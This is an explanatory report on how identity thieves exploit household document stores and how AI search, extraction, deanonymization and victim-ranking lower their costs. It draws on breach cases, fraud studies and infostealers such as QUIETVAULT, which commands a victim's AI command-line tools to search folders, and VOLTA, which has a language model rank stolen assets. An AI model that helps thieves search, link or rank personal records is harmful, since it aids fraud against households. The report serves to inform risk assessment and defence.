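These protections cover payments that the customer did not authorise. An American who is tricked into sending money by a caller posing as the bank generally has no federal right to get it back. British banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, and since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. If a thief uses a US household's private records to open a credit card, a lender will probably bear most of the loss, but the household may lose its savings if the thief quotes those records in a convincing phone call.

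### Why nobody can trace thefts to a document store

No published statistic shows how many identity thefts began with someone's own collection of documents, whether or not an AI system could search it. Most victims could not supply this information. In the 2021 survey, 21 percent knew how the thief had obtained their details, and 5 percent knew anything about the thief.

The survey does not measure how often thieves take documents from victims' own computers. Its single category for "cyber-enabled" methods covers online purchases, scam emails and calls, and electronic access to a computer or phone at home or work, so a stolen folder of scans would be counted with a card number taken from an online shop. This category accounted for 37.5 percent of the victims who knew the method, or about 8 percent of all victims. Among victims of new-account fraud who knew the source, only 8 percent named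 a cyber-enabled method, while 30 percent said the thief had stolen the details from files held by an employer or company. That is weak evidence against home computers as a major source, because most victims of new-account fraud did not know the source.

The FTC sorts identity theft reports by what the thief did, such as opening a credit card or filing a tax return, and Cifas sorts cases by type of fraud. Neither system shows whether the thief got the information from a cloud folder. The Identity Theft Resource Center does record how information got out, and unauthorised access to a device rose from 15 to 27 percent of those cases in a year. But many victims of unauthorised device access could say only that someone had "hacked" their phone or computer, not when or how.

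The organisation could connect an exposure with later misuse for only 395 people. Of the 157 whose devices a thief had accessed, 87 percent suffered account takeover, probably because the thief could use accounts that were already logged in. Of the 48 whose details came from a company's data breach, 62 percent suffered new-account fraud. This suggests that when a thief gets into a device, access to logged-in accounts matters more than stored scans, but nobody recorded whether any of the 157 also had passport scans that the thief opened.

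Identity theft is harder to trace when several parties hold copies of the same details. A thief who opens a loan with a household's details could have got them from the folder, the employer, the accountant or the previous lender. NCJA, a US criminal justice association, reports from the same survey that 24 percent of victims had received a breach notice in the past year, compared with 11 percent of other people. However, a notice does not establish that the breach caused the theft, and three-quarters of victims had not received one.

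AI assistants that can search personal documents are another source of identity theft that nobody counts. The survey's interviews ended in December 2021, before such assistants were in common use, so its figures cannot reflect their effect. Measuring it would require linking the files a thief opened, or the questions the thief asked the assistant, to a fraud that may happen years later and may be committed by someone who bought the data. The household might have a record of the thief's access if its software keeps logs. The bank that approved the loan has a record of the fraud but no reason to ask for those logs.

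## The exposure that existed before AI search

The household's records were at risk long before it could ask a language model about them. Old mail and cloud drives held forgotten copies, anyone who got into an account could search it by keyword, and car hire firms, lenders and employers kept their own files. Any risk from an assistant comes on top of that exposure. Judging how much it adds requires knowing what a thief could already find and how often thieves looked.

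### Forgotten files in mailboxes and drives

Cloud services keep files until somebody deletes them, and even free accounts have room for thousands of documents. In an online survey, researchers showed 100 Dropbox and Google Drive users ten files each from their own accounts. The users had forgotten half of those files. Eighty-three percent of users wanted to delete at least one file, and 13 percent wanted to stop sharing at least one. The researchers drew the files from different groups rather than purely at random, so people do not necessarily forget half of everything they store. Still, someone listing the contents of a drive from memory would probably leave out a lot.

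Email accounts can also hold private files that their owners do not know are there. For *I Saw Images I Didn't Even Know I Had* (2015), Clark, Snyder and colleagues paid 30 Gmail users $60 each to look through their own accounts with software that gathered every attached image and let them delete any they chose. Sixteen found private pictures that they had not known were there and would not want others to see, and 11 deleted some. Nine said they saved passwords in their email. Many of the pictures were probably there because mail programs automatically keep a copy of everything a person sends. One participant thought that getting rid of a photo now meant checking "probably 15 different places".

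The participants came from the classified-ads site Craigslist and were younger and better educated than most Americans, so the exact share is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. The study was about embarrassing pictures, not passports, but a passport photographed for a letting agent reaches the sent folder in the same way, and its owner may have less reason to remember it. When asked what would happen if their pictures got out, 25 of the 30 mentioned embarrassment. People who delete files because of that worry will tend to remove holiday photos and leave tax returns.

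Peter Snyder and Chris Kanich, computer scientists at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tried to show people what a thief could get from a mailbox. Their Cloudsweeper service connected to a Gmail account with the owner's permission, worked out which shops and services had sent mail there, and added up what criminals would pay for each of those accounts. Brian Krebs, a US cybersecurity reporter, wrote on his website KrebsOnSecurity (2013) that one of his own accounts was worth $28.90. A thief with access to it could have taken over accounts at Amazon, Apple, PayPal and several other companies. More than 25,000 people signed up for Cloudsweeper in the week after the pricing feature appeared (Lemos, 2013, *Cloudsweeper Project Estimates Your Inbox’s Worth to Criminals*). Snyder told Lemos that people were surprised that one email account could give access to a hundred others.

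The pair also built a tool that let users find passwords that companies had emailed them in readable form, then delete or encrypt them. The accompanying paper, *CloudSweeper* (2013), describes webmail as a single point of failure for people's online identities. Kanich told Krebs that removing old passwords had limited value, because a thief with access to the mailbox could ask each site for a new one.

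Cloudsweeper's price is a poor guide to the household's risk because it covers only the accounts that a mailbox can unlock. A passport scan or tax return in the same mailbox added nothing to the total. The price is also a small sum for a thief with one victim, but a thousand mailboxes at $28.90 each would come to $28,900.

### What thieves did once they were inside

Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, studied what happened when people, rather than programs, broke into Google accounts. Most hijackings were automated and used the account to send spam. In their slides, Bursztein and colleagues describe the manual hijackers as professional scammers who followed a strict playbook. Weise (2014), in *Hijackers get up close and personal with hacked accounts*, reports that these operations were offices full of low-level workers who kept normal business hours.

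Manual hijacking was rare. The paper's average, as quoted by the software site MajorGeeks, was nine incidents per million Google users per day. At that rate, about 3,300 users per million, or roughly one in 300, would be hijacked in a year if nobody was a victim twice. The researchers collected their data between 2011 and 2014, so the figure reflects the risk at that time rather than today.

Dark Reading's *Manual Account Hijacks Much More Dangerous Than Bot Takeovers* reports that most of the hijackers got passwords through fake login pages, and that about 14 percent of the people who reached such a page filled it in. The hijackers entered about a fifth of the accounts within 30 minutes of getting the password. After getting in, they spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth more effort.

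Three minutes is enough for a few keyword searches. According to Slate (2014), the most common searches included "wire transfer", "bank", "investment", the Spanish words for "transfer" and "bank", and the Chinese for "account statement". Slate's list doesn't include "passport" or "tax". These hijackers were looking for pending transfers, or for account holders with enough money to be worth pursuing. They also used each victim to reach others, since contacts of a hijacked account were 36 times as likely to be hijacked as users in a random sample.

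What a thief could have found depended on where the household kept its records. In a searchable folder, a search for "bank" would have returned 168 monthly statements, and the thief would have known within seconds which banks the two adults used. If the records were scattered, the thief would have seen only what was in one person's mailbox, and a search would have missed any photographed page with no text layer. The thief would not have had time to read everything in either case. Reading the household's 1,500 pages at 30 seconds each would take twelve and a half hours, 250 times as long as the average hijacker spent on this first look.

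Other researchers have studied thieves by leaking passwords to accounts that the researchers controlled. In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini released the passwords of 100 Gmail accounts and monitored them for seven months. Some visitors only looked around, some searched for valuable information (the researchers called them "gold diggers"), and others sent spam or changed the password to lock the owner out. A follow-up, *Email Babel* (2017), filled the accounts with fake financial information, hidden so that finding it took some effort. The researchers could not see intruders' exact search terms, and they could no longer monitor an account once somebody changed its password.

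For *Honey Sheets* (2016), researchers posted links to five spreadsheets of invented bank details on a text-sharing website and monitored the spreadsheets for 72 days. Some visitors deleted account details and others left insults or warnings, which suggests that not everyone who finds leaked documents is a thief.

These experiments and the Google study probably describe different groups. Someone who picks up a password from a public website may be curious or inexperienced, whereas a member of a hijacking team does this as an office job. The bait was also financial data rather than scanned identity documents, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a thief would do with a folder of passports. They show that much illicit access ends without fraud, even when the material looks valuable.

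### The IDScan breach

A household can tidy its own folders but not the folders of organisations that have checked its documents. In 2026, one such organisation's collection of documents went on sale.

On 31 August a source told Krebs about Nexus, a new service on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), its operators advertised it on Exploit, a Russian cybercrime forum, and offered Krebs's Virginia driving licence as a free sample. They claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences from the US and Canada, over 10 million identity cards, over three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. Customers could search the records, see a preview with the important details blacked out, and pay for the full record.

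An empty search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results on each, or about 172 million records. This matched the sellers' claims, but the count came from their own website. Krebs therefore asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look for their licences, and found nine. Each image carried a date and time, and all nine people confirmed they had been travelling on or very close to that date.

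The dates also helped Krebs trace the source. His licence was scanned on a day in June 2025 when he flew to a family funeral. He first suspected the airport, but he had shown a passport there. His mother's licence was also on Nexus, scanned within seconds of his, and they had handed over their licences together at a Hertz car rental desk. The security researcher Zach Edwards matched his own scan to a trip to Las Vegas, where a cannabis shop had scanned his licence. The shop's chain had an exclusive agreement with IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for businesses, and IDScan's website also listed Hertz as a customer.

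Krebs's record contained six images, showing the front and back of the licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light, all of which IDScan's equipment uses. Unlike a household scan, the Nexus images recorded the security features that show up under ultraviolet light. The stolen set is better than anything in the household's folder, but a picture of an ultraviolet pattern does not glow under an ultraviolet lamp, so staff who inspect the physical card should not be fooled.

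The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on 1 September, and Nexus disappeared from the dark web soon after Krebs published the story. IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans for sale*, reports that the notice was hard to find because its page was set to keep search engines from listing it. IDScan stressed in the notice that full access to the stolen data "required payment", but that would not stop criminals from buying it. The company offered free credit monitoring to people whose data the thieves might have taken, and several people sued.

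On 17 September IDScan told the Illinois attorney general's office that intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026, and estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected. Whittaker (2026) notes in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that the company did not explain how it reached that estimate. On 28 September, Gonzales (2026) reported in *IDScan Breach Filing* on a filing that also gave a figure of 13 million.

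The company's estimate of 15 million people is less than a tenth of the 153 million licences that Nexus advertised. One explanation is that Nexus counted scans, not people. IDScan says its systems carry out more than 21 million checks a month, so they could produce 153 million scans in a little over seven months, and a regular customer of a cannabis shop might appear dozens of times. But 15 million people would be under 6 percent of US residents aged 16 or over. At that rate, Krebs would have expected only one or two matches even if he had looked for 25 people, and he found nine. Krebs's circle may well rent cars and travel more than most people, but the company's estimate still looks low.

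The start date in the filing is also several months later than the sellers' account, since they claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan does not show which is right, because an intruder who first gained access in April 2026 could have copied the June 2025 scan if IDScan still had it. In that case, IDScan had kept a scan from a car rental check for at least ten months. Caesars Entertainment, a casino company that IDScan listed as a client, said it had not authorised IDScan to keep data from its accounts.

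Criminals may still have scans of the adults' licences even if the household deletes its own copies. If either adult had rented a car or visited a venue that scans licences, a thief might have been able to find that person on Nexus without access to any household files. The site is offline, so the adults cannot look themselves up. Larry Baldwin, an investigator at the cybersecurity firm Cybera, told Krebs that lenders commonly accept state licences as proof of identity for new credit. Baldwin also said the images connect a face to a name and address, which is a greater danger than fraud for some people, such as those hiding from a violent partner.

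A thief could search Nexus with an ordinary search box, without AI, because someone else had already scanned the documents, labelled them and put them into one database.

### Superget and the trade in look-ups

An earlier service sold the same convenience without stealing a database. Ngô Minh Hiếu, a Vietnamese hacker, started an online shop called Superget around 2010, after other hackers told him that stolen identities were worth more than stolen cards because a bank cannot cancel an identity. ProPublica reports that Hiếu first used a weakness in the website of MicroBilt, a US consumer credit reporting firm, to take over customers' accounts and run searches. When MicroBilt shut him out, he used forged papers to pose as a private investigator from Singapore and got an account at Court Ventures, which resold personal information. Superget's customers paid for the results of searches on particular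 people, singly or in bulk, and some resold them in other countries.

The shop offered data on about 200 million Americans, and by age 22 Hiếu was earning $100,000 to $150,000 a month. Secret Service agents lured him to the US territory of Guam in February 2013 and arrested him. Afterwards an agent, Matt O'Neill, spent two years posing as Hiếu in messages to Superget's customers to ask why they wanted the data. Most said they wanted to file false tax returns. The tax authorities estimated that criminals had used data from the shop to file returns in the names of nearly 14,000 people and claim $65 million in refunds, or about $4,600 a person.

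By about 2022, similar shops had become much easier to use. ProPublica found automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram that sold people's details, charging $10 for a Social Security number and $40 for a driving licence. At those prices, a thief could have tried to buy both numbers for each of the household's two adults for $100. Telegram removed the accounts after ProPublica asked about them, but the security firm Flashpoint had seen about 100 websites offering stolen identities in the previous year.

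Much of the supply came from files that organisations had left open to anyone. *Stratosphere* (2023) describes a search for "buckets", the storage folders that organisations rent from cloud companies. The search found about 173,000 whose contents anyone could list, and 10.6 percent of these held sensitive data. One travel agency had exposed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports. The researchers mostly relied on file names and other descriptions rather than the documents, so they would probably have missed a passport scan with a name like "IMG_2041".

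Intruders can find an exposed database within hours. According to ProPublica, the security researcher Volodymyr Diachenko deliberately exposed one in 2020, and the first intruder got in after 8 hours and 35 minutes. Another 174 intrusions followed over 12 days, until somebody deleted the contents and demanded a ransom.

Companies have little financial reason to be more careful. ProPublica cites a study of 56,000 security incidents in which a data breach typically cost the company about $200,000. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the reporters that consumers bear the cost instead.

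### How often stolen records led to fraud

Far more people have their details stolen than suffer a fraud that can be traced to the theft. In 2007 the GAO published a review of the 24 largest breaches reported in the news between January 2000 and June 2005. It found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three of them, and of fraudulent opening of new accounts after one. It found no clear link to identity theft for 18, and had too little information to judge the other two.

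The lack of a known link between a breach and identity theft is weak evidence of safety. Few victims know how a thief got their details, according to the government's 2021 survey, and investigators rarely know more. Some breaches in that period also involved lost equipment or stolen computers, and the person who ended up with the data may never have wanted it.

ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud detection to lenders, could look for misuse more directly because it saw large numbers of credit applications. In 2005 it examined about 500,000 identities from four breaches for signs of misuse. In the breach with the highest rate, 0.098 percent of the identities had been misused. The company could count only fraud that had already happened and had passed through lenders in its network, so it would have missed a thief who waited three years or who filed a false tax return instead of applying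 for a card.

The figure for Superget is lower, though hardly comparable. Its 14,000 known tax victims are 0.007 percent of the 200 million people the shop covered, or about one in 14,000. But customers never bought most of those people's records, and the published account does not include the number of people whose records they did buy. The rate among that smaller group must have been much higher.

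In 2012, hackers copied millions of tax records from South Carolina's Department of Revenue. In *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, Mikhed and Vogan (2018) compared people whose records were taken with people whose records were not, treating the breach as a natural experiment because residents had done nothing to cause it. Some of the people whose records were taken froze their credit files, but they kept using their existing cards as usual and did not change lenders. People who had only heard the news hardly reacted. The design is stronger than the GAO's or ID Analytics', but it mainly measures what consumers did to protect themselves. Freezing a credit file may also have prevented fraud that would otherwise have happened, so a lack of visible damage would not show that the data was harmless.

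These figures suggest that the typical person in a large breach faced a small extra risk. They are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody stole the household's folder, because they are averages over hundreds of thousands of people, most of whose records no thief ever looked at. The folder would hold much fuller records on only three people.

### Did thieves run out of time?

ID Analytics had an explanation for the low rates. A credit application takes about five minutes to fill in, so a thief who worked 6.5 hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year would need more than 50 years to use a million identities once each. The same assumptions give these times for other collections:

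| Collection | Time to use each identity once |
|---|---|
| The household of three | 15 minutes |
| A bookkeeper's 40 clients | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Superget's 14,000 known tax victims | About 9 months |
| IDScan's lower estimate, 13 million people | About 670 years |
| The 153 million licences on Nexus | About 7,800 years |

If thieves' limited time is the explanation, misuse rates should fall as breaches get larger, and ID Analytics did find higher rates in smaller breaches. The hijackers in the Google study also treated their time as scarce, working office hours and spending three minutes on each account.

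It fits Superget much less well. If each false tax return took a whole hour, and the two dozen or so people whom O'Neill's evidence helped to prosecute had filed all 14,000, each would have filed about 580. That is about 18 weeks' work at the weekly hours ID Analytics used. They had plenty of time to file more, and Superget could have sold them the names. Something else must have held them back, such as look-up fees, the tax office's checks or the difficulty of collecting refunds without getting caught. Some of the fraud may also have gone undetected.

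The fraud against US unemployment insurance during the pandemic supports the same conclusion. ProPublica reports loss estimates ranging from about $90 billion to $250 billion or more, and says that identity theft made the fraud possible. Stolen details had been cheap and plentiful for years before that. The main change was that governments were paying out large sums quickly, which made each application worth the work for criminals.

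So thieves' time did limit misuse, but how much depended on what they could earn per hour. Two things have raised those earnings since 2005. Look-up services now save buyers the work of obtaining and sorting a stolen database, and they divide the remaining work among many buyers, each of whom needs only a few names. Nexus's 7,800 years of work for one person would take 100,000 people about four weeks. Language models can also take over some of the reading and form-filling.

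The time limit never protected the household from someone who had its folder and knew what to look for, because 15 minutes is no obstacle. It gave more protection against a thief who had the files but did not know what was in them. In 2014 that thief would have tried a few words such as "bank", then had to either read for twelve hours or move on to the next account.

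## What AI search and extraction change for a thief

To make money from a household's copied files, a thief must find the useful ones, read them, link the facts in them, rank the records and victims by value, and then use the most valuable. Ordinary software has done part of this work for decades, so AI search and extraction are a change only where they do more than that software did.

| Step | What text recognition and keyword search already did | What newer AI adds |
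|---|---|---|
| Finding | Brought up files containing a word the thief could guess | Finds files in other languages and answers questions that share no word with the page |
| Reading | Picked out numbers with a fixed format | Works out what each value means, even on poor scans and in handwriting |
| Linking | Matched records that share a number | Matches records that only describe the same person |
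| Ranking | Sorted by a figure that someone had already extracted | Estimates what a mixed pile of records is worth |
| Using | Filled in forms and standard letters | Writes tailored messages and forges documents and faces |

### Finding the right files

Keyword search works well for thieves who know which words to look for, like the people who hijacked Google accounts in the early 2010s. It works less well for a thief who doesn't know the language of the documents. *LLMs & Ransomware*, a report by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, gives the example of a Russian-speaking criminal who might overlook files called "Fatura" or "Rechnung", the Turkish and German words for an invoice. With a language model, the same criminal can ask for every document about debts without knowing the victim's language.

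A thief can't answer some useful questions with a keyword search alone, such as how much money a family has. In a searchable folder of the household's documents, the thief would have to open the latest statement for each account, the newest tax return and perhaps a mortgage statement. An AI model connected to the folder can usually retrieve the right pages and add up the figures.

Malware has already used victims' own AI tools to find files. SentinelLABS describes QUIETVAULT, which Google's threat researchers identified in August 2025. It looks for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer and instructs them to search the victim's folders. The instruction covered cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files, but a one-sentence change could add passports or tax returns. If a household's AI assistant can read its folders, an intruder could use it to search them too.

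### Reading them

Before language models, software mostly extracted facts from documents by matching patterns. A program that looks for groups of three, two and four digits with hyphens between them will find many US Social Security numbers. This works for facts with a fixed format but not for those that people write in many different ways.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, compared these methods on 100 invented personal web pages. Patterns and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, both found every email address. GPT-4 got 98 percent of phone numbers exactly right, while patterns got 36 percent and keyword search 17 percent. For occupations, which have no fixed format, GPT-4 scored 78 percent on a measure of word overlap and patterns scored 1 percent. The invented pages probably exaggerate the difference, since on the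 real web pages of university professors GPT-4 got 87 percent of phone numbers and patterns got 63 percent. However, the difference may be larger with current models, because GPT-4 is several generations old and patterns have hardly changed.

A newer experiment helps to separate recognising text from understanding it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the insurer John Hancock, tested eleven systems on 750 cheque images that the researchers had generated. Each system had to return the payee, the amount, the date and the bank. Its F1 score would be 1 if it found every value and added no wrong ones, and 0 if it got nothing right. Two of the systems used the same Microsoft product to turn the image into text. The one that then used hand-written patterns to pick out the values scored 0.395 and did not get all four right on a single cheque. The one that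 used GPT-4.1 instead scored 0.917. Because both used the same text recognition, most of the gap must come from working out which piece of text was the payee and which was the date, though someone who spent longer on the patterns might have narrowed it.

Thieves do not need a commercial model for this. After training on about 3,000 example cheques, a small model that anyone can download scored 0.985 and took 3.5 seconds per cheque, while GPT-5 scored 0.928 and took 26 seconds. But the training did not transfer well to other layouts. An even smaller model from the same family, which had scored 0.983, fell to 0.593 on 400 Indian-style cheques and gave the same date for all of them. A household's folder contains dozens of layouts, from payslips to insurance cards, so a general model would suit a thief better than one trained on a single form.

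*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, including general models, on a more varied set of 370 business documents of 67 types, some of them scanned or handwritten. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but the scores of other companies' models are still useful. Qwen3.6, a Chinese model that people can run on their own hardware, scored 92 percent on both scanned and handwritten documents, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 71 percent on scans and 74 percent on handwriting.

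Both models did badly on long documents. Gemini scored 88 percent on documents up to ten pages long and 28 percent on those over 50 pages, mostly because it left out entries from long lists. This weakness would not protect the household, whose documents average two and a half pages. Bad handwriting would not protect it either, so a scanned notebook of passwords that keyword search would have missed now belongs with the most urgent items in the inventory.

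A score of 92 percent still means that roughly one value in twelve is wrong, and the general models did not show where on the page they had found each value. Such errors would be a serious problem for an accountant but less of one for a thief. A thief can catch many of them by using the check digits that come with passport numbers or by comparing the tax number across seven years of returns. If a mistake gets through and a lender rejects the application, the thief can try another victim.

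### What it costs to read 1,500 pages

A person needs twelve and a half hours to read the household's 1,500 pages, and their labor would cost $375 at $30 an hour or $62.50 at $5 an hour.

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. The household's pages contain about three million characters, or 750,000 tokens. Until the end of 2026, Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reading every page would therefore cost $0.56, and writing 200 tokens of notes on each would add $1.13, for a total of $1.69. The total would rise to $3.38 when Google's prices double in January 2027. Reading the same text with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, would cost $6 before any notes, since Anthropic's price list implies a rate of $8 per million input tokens.

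These figures assume that the pages have already been converted to text. If the thief has only images, the costs Zhang and colleagues measured are a better guide, although their systems had to fill in long forms from dense business documents, which is more than most thieves would need.

| How the thief reads the 1,500 pages | Cost |
|---|---|
| A person at $30 an hour | $375 |
| A person at $5 an hour | $62.50 |
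| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from recognised text, with notes | $1.69 |
| Commercial vision models, from images, at 1 cent a page or less | Up to $15 |
| Coding agents, from images, at 16 to 28 cents a page | $243 to $417 |

The coding agents, which write small programs and check their own work, cost about as much as a well-paid person. Extremely careful reading is not yet cheap, but thieves rarely need it.

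Extraction time depends on how many pages the thief processes at once. At GPT-5's speed of 26 seconds a cheque, 1,500 pages would take 11 hours one after another, hardly faster than a person. Processing 50 at a time would cut that to about 13 minutes. The small downloadable model would need about an hour and a half on one data-centre graphics card.

In the US government's 2021 survey, thieves who got anything of value from a victim got a median of $200. Paying someone $375 to read a whole archive would have lost money on a typical victim, and even $62.50 would have taken almost a third of the $200. At $1.69, reading everything takes less than one percent. Most of those thefts involved only a card or an existing account, and a full archive is probably worth more. Still, the difference in cost may explain why a hijacker in 2014 would have tried a few keywords and moved on, while a thief today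 can read the whole archive.

These changes apply to a thief who uses their own AI model, so a household cannot avoid them by refusing to use AI. Scattered photographs of documents, which no keyword search could read ten years ago, now cost a cent each to read. A thief who has already copied the files therefore saves little money by using the household's own assistant.

An AI assistant could be much more useful to a thief who has access for only a few minutes. The household's 1,500 scanned pages, at around three megabytes each, would take half an hour to copy over a 20-megabit connection. The recognised text is only three megabytes and would take about a second, so a searchable folder gives a hurried thief most of the facts even without an assistant. An assistant also lets the thief ask questions without copying anything. In three minutes, the thief could get the passport numbers, the account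 balances and the accountant's name, and would need to download only the few most useful images.

### Linking the records to a person

The pages in the household's folder are easy to link to each other because almost every page has a name or address on it. It is harder to link the folder to something outside it, such as a social media account under a nickname or records from another breach. An ordinary database can match the folder to outside records without AI if both contain the same Social Security number, but if they share only a job, a home town and a child's age, matching them used to take an investigator.

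In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI could replace a human investigator. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67 percent), wrongly named 25, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

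In a second test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model summarised each person, software shortlisted people with similar summaries, and stronger models compared the candidates. Set to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time, the system found 45 percent of the matches. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

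The protection a pseudonym gives still seems to depend on how much a person posts, although Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. When they tried to match people across film forums using only their comments about films, they found 2.8 percent of the matches at the same 99 percent standard. At a 90 percent standard, they identified 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The researchers also point out that the Hacker News users had chosen to link their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who wanted to hide.

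For *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system in which four AI agents collect someone's public posts and work out personal details from them. It produced an average of 86 details per person for 250 Reddit users, fewer than 5 percent of whom had posted an explicit identifier. The researchers then searched LinkedIn for the ten users who seemed easiest to identify and narrowed each to fewer than five profiles. One user's location, occupation, education and gender were enough to single out one profile. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per person, while a human took about an hour and cost fifty times as much.

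A thief with the household's whole folder would have little use for AutoProfiler, because a tax return states facts such as occupation and income that the system had to infer from people's posts. AutoProfiler would be more useful to a thief who had only a payslip from an old mailbox or one purchased driving licence scan. Keeping records scattered protects the household because each place holds only some of the information, but easy linking weakens that protection by letting a thief fill in some of the rest from public posts and other breaches. The thief might find the employer, the relatives and the bank this way, but will not find the passport number.

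### Ranking the victims

Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, login sessions and files from a victim's device. They can collect more data than a small criminal group can look through, and in 2026 researchers found some infostealers that use AI to sort it.

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, which Cisco Talos examined. VOLTA copies browser passwords, payment cards, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions, then compiles a file on the victim that includes a home address, an employer and an estimated birth year. If it has a session for the victim's Gmail, it searches for purchase receipts to confirm the address. It then sends the file to a commercial language model, which writes a report ranking the victim's assets as low, medium or high by how easily a criminal could turn them into money. The report also covers the victim's security habits, and the model is instructed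 to look for connections between personal details and the passwords the victim chooses, which is a good reason not to base a password on a street or a university.

Fetterman's account shows that VOLTA exists and how it works, but does not include a victim count. The stolen items he lists are mostly credentials and wallets rather than scanned documents, so his account is not evidence that VOLTA reads tax returns. VOLTA's author seems to be selling it, because the program has blank slots for each customer's account details (Markovic, 2026, *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*). If so, buyers do not need to know how to build a sorting system.

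Dolphin X, another infostealer for Windows, ranks infected computers so that its operators know which to look at first. Varonis, a data security company, found a seller advertising it on a criminal forum. According to PCrisk's *Dolphin X Malware Uses AI To Rank Victims By Value*, its "AI Profiler" scores each computer using the websites its user visits and the software installed on it. Varonis studied the control panel in a laboratory, not on a victim's computer, and could not tell which AI model produces the scores. A simple formula could produce the same kind of ranking, and the seller has an incentive to call it AI.

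The ransomware group TITAN, which steals from companies, says its AI tool sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, looks for signs of tax evasion and works out the largest ransom the victim can afford. It also says the tool processes up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. Samusenko (2026) reports this in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta on research by the security company Positive Technologies. The only evidence for the claims is the group's own word.

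If the 700 gigabytes were plain text, they would be about 175 billion tokens, which would cost about $131,000 to process at Gemini's current price. TITAN says it uses its own computers, but reading all of it would still take an enormous number of them. If the claim is true, the tool probably rules out most files by name and type and has a model read only a small part of the rest. That would be enough to find a folder of employees' passport scans or a bookkeeper's 40 client returns. The millions of dull files in a stolen company archive have helped protect people whose documents are among them, and good sorting would remove much of that protection.

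SentinelLABS warns against overinterpreting a few cases. Most of what researchers know about criminals' use of language models comes from the companies that run the models and, occasionally, from victims who find traces of a model. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that an extortionist had used Claude Code to decide which data to steal and how much money to demand. SentinelLABS concludes that language models make competent gangs faster and let them work in more languages, but have not produced a new kind of attack. That assessment predates the reports on VOLTA and TITAN, but neither contradicts it.

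### Was reading ever the bottleneck?

Faster reading makes little difference if something else, such as the difficulty of breaking in, limits how much thieves can steal. Irina Mezheneva, an engineer at the Russian security company Gazinformservice, told Samusenko that getting into a company's network and staying there is still difficult engineering work, which AI has not radically simplified. In her view, AI mainly helps with the stages that need less skill, including sorting stolen files.

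Thieves are also limited by how hard it is to get the money out, as the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012). US banks can often reverse unauthorised transfers, so a thief who sends a victim's money to their own account is likely to lose it again and may also reveal who they are. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse, such as cash wired abroad. When the bank cancels the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. Few people can be talked into this, so thieves run out of mules long before they run out of stolen passwords. If Florêncio and Herley are right, neither cheaper passwords nor documents that are easier to read would increase theft much.

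Much of the evidence fits, including the surge in unemployment fraud when governments were paying out large sums and the tiny share of Superget's data that its customers used. VOLTA's design also fits, since it ranks assets by how easily they turn into money and looks for cryptocurrency, which nobody can recall once the thief has sent it.

However, Florêncio and Herley were writing about passwords to existing bank accounts. A folder of identity documents can help a thief open a bank account in someone else's name and receive stolen money there, without recruiting one of the mules they consider scarce. In new-account and refund fraud, the money comes from a lender or a tax office that believes it is paying the right person, so there may be no victim watching the account, and the payment may not be reversed quickly.

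Ranking households can still help a thief who is short of mules. Suppose a thief holds the records of 1,000 households and can get money out through only ten. Reading everything would take one person 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work, so the thief would have to choose after a quick look. A model could read all 1,000 collections for about $1,700 and pick the ten with the largest balances and the most complete documents. The number of victims would stay at ten, but the average loss would probably rise. Risk would shift from households with little money to those with substantial savings and well-organised folders.

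### Forged documents, false faces and tailored messages

AI also affects how thieves use the records. A scan of a real passport lacks the features that a careful check looks for, and it shows the victim's face, not the thief's. Image generators make it easier to produce a convincing picture of a document with real details and a different photo, or a video of the victim's face moving.

The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks in November 2024 that criminals were using AI-made documents, photographs and videos to get around identity checks. It said banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023. Entrust, which sells identity checks and so profits from concern about forgeries, said that digital forgeries of documents rose by 244 percent in 2024 and that it saw an attempt to use a deepfake (a faked face or voice) every five minutes. Its figures count attempts it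 caught, so they do not show how many succeeded.

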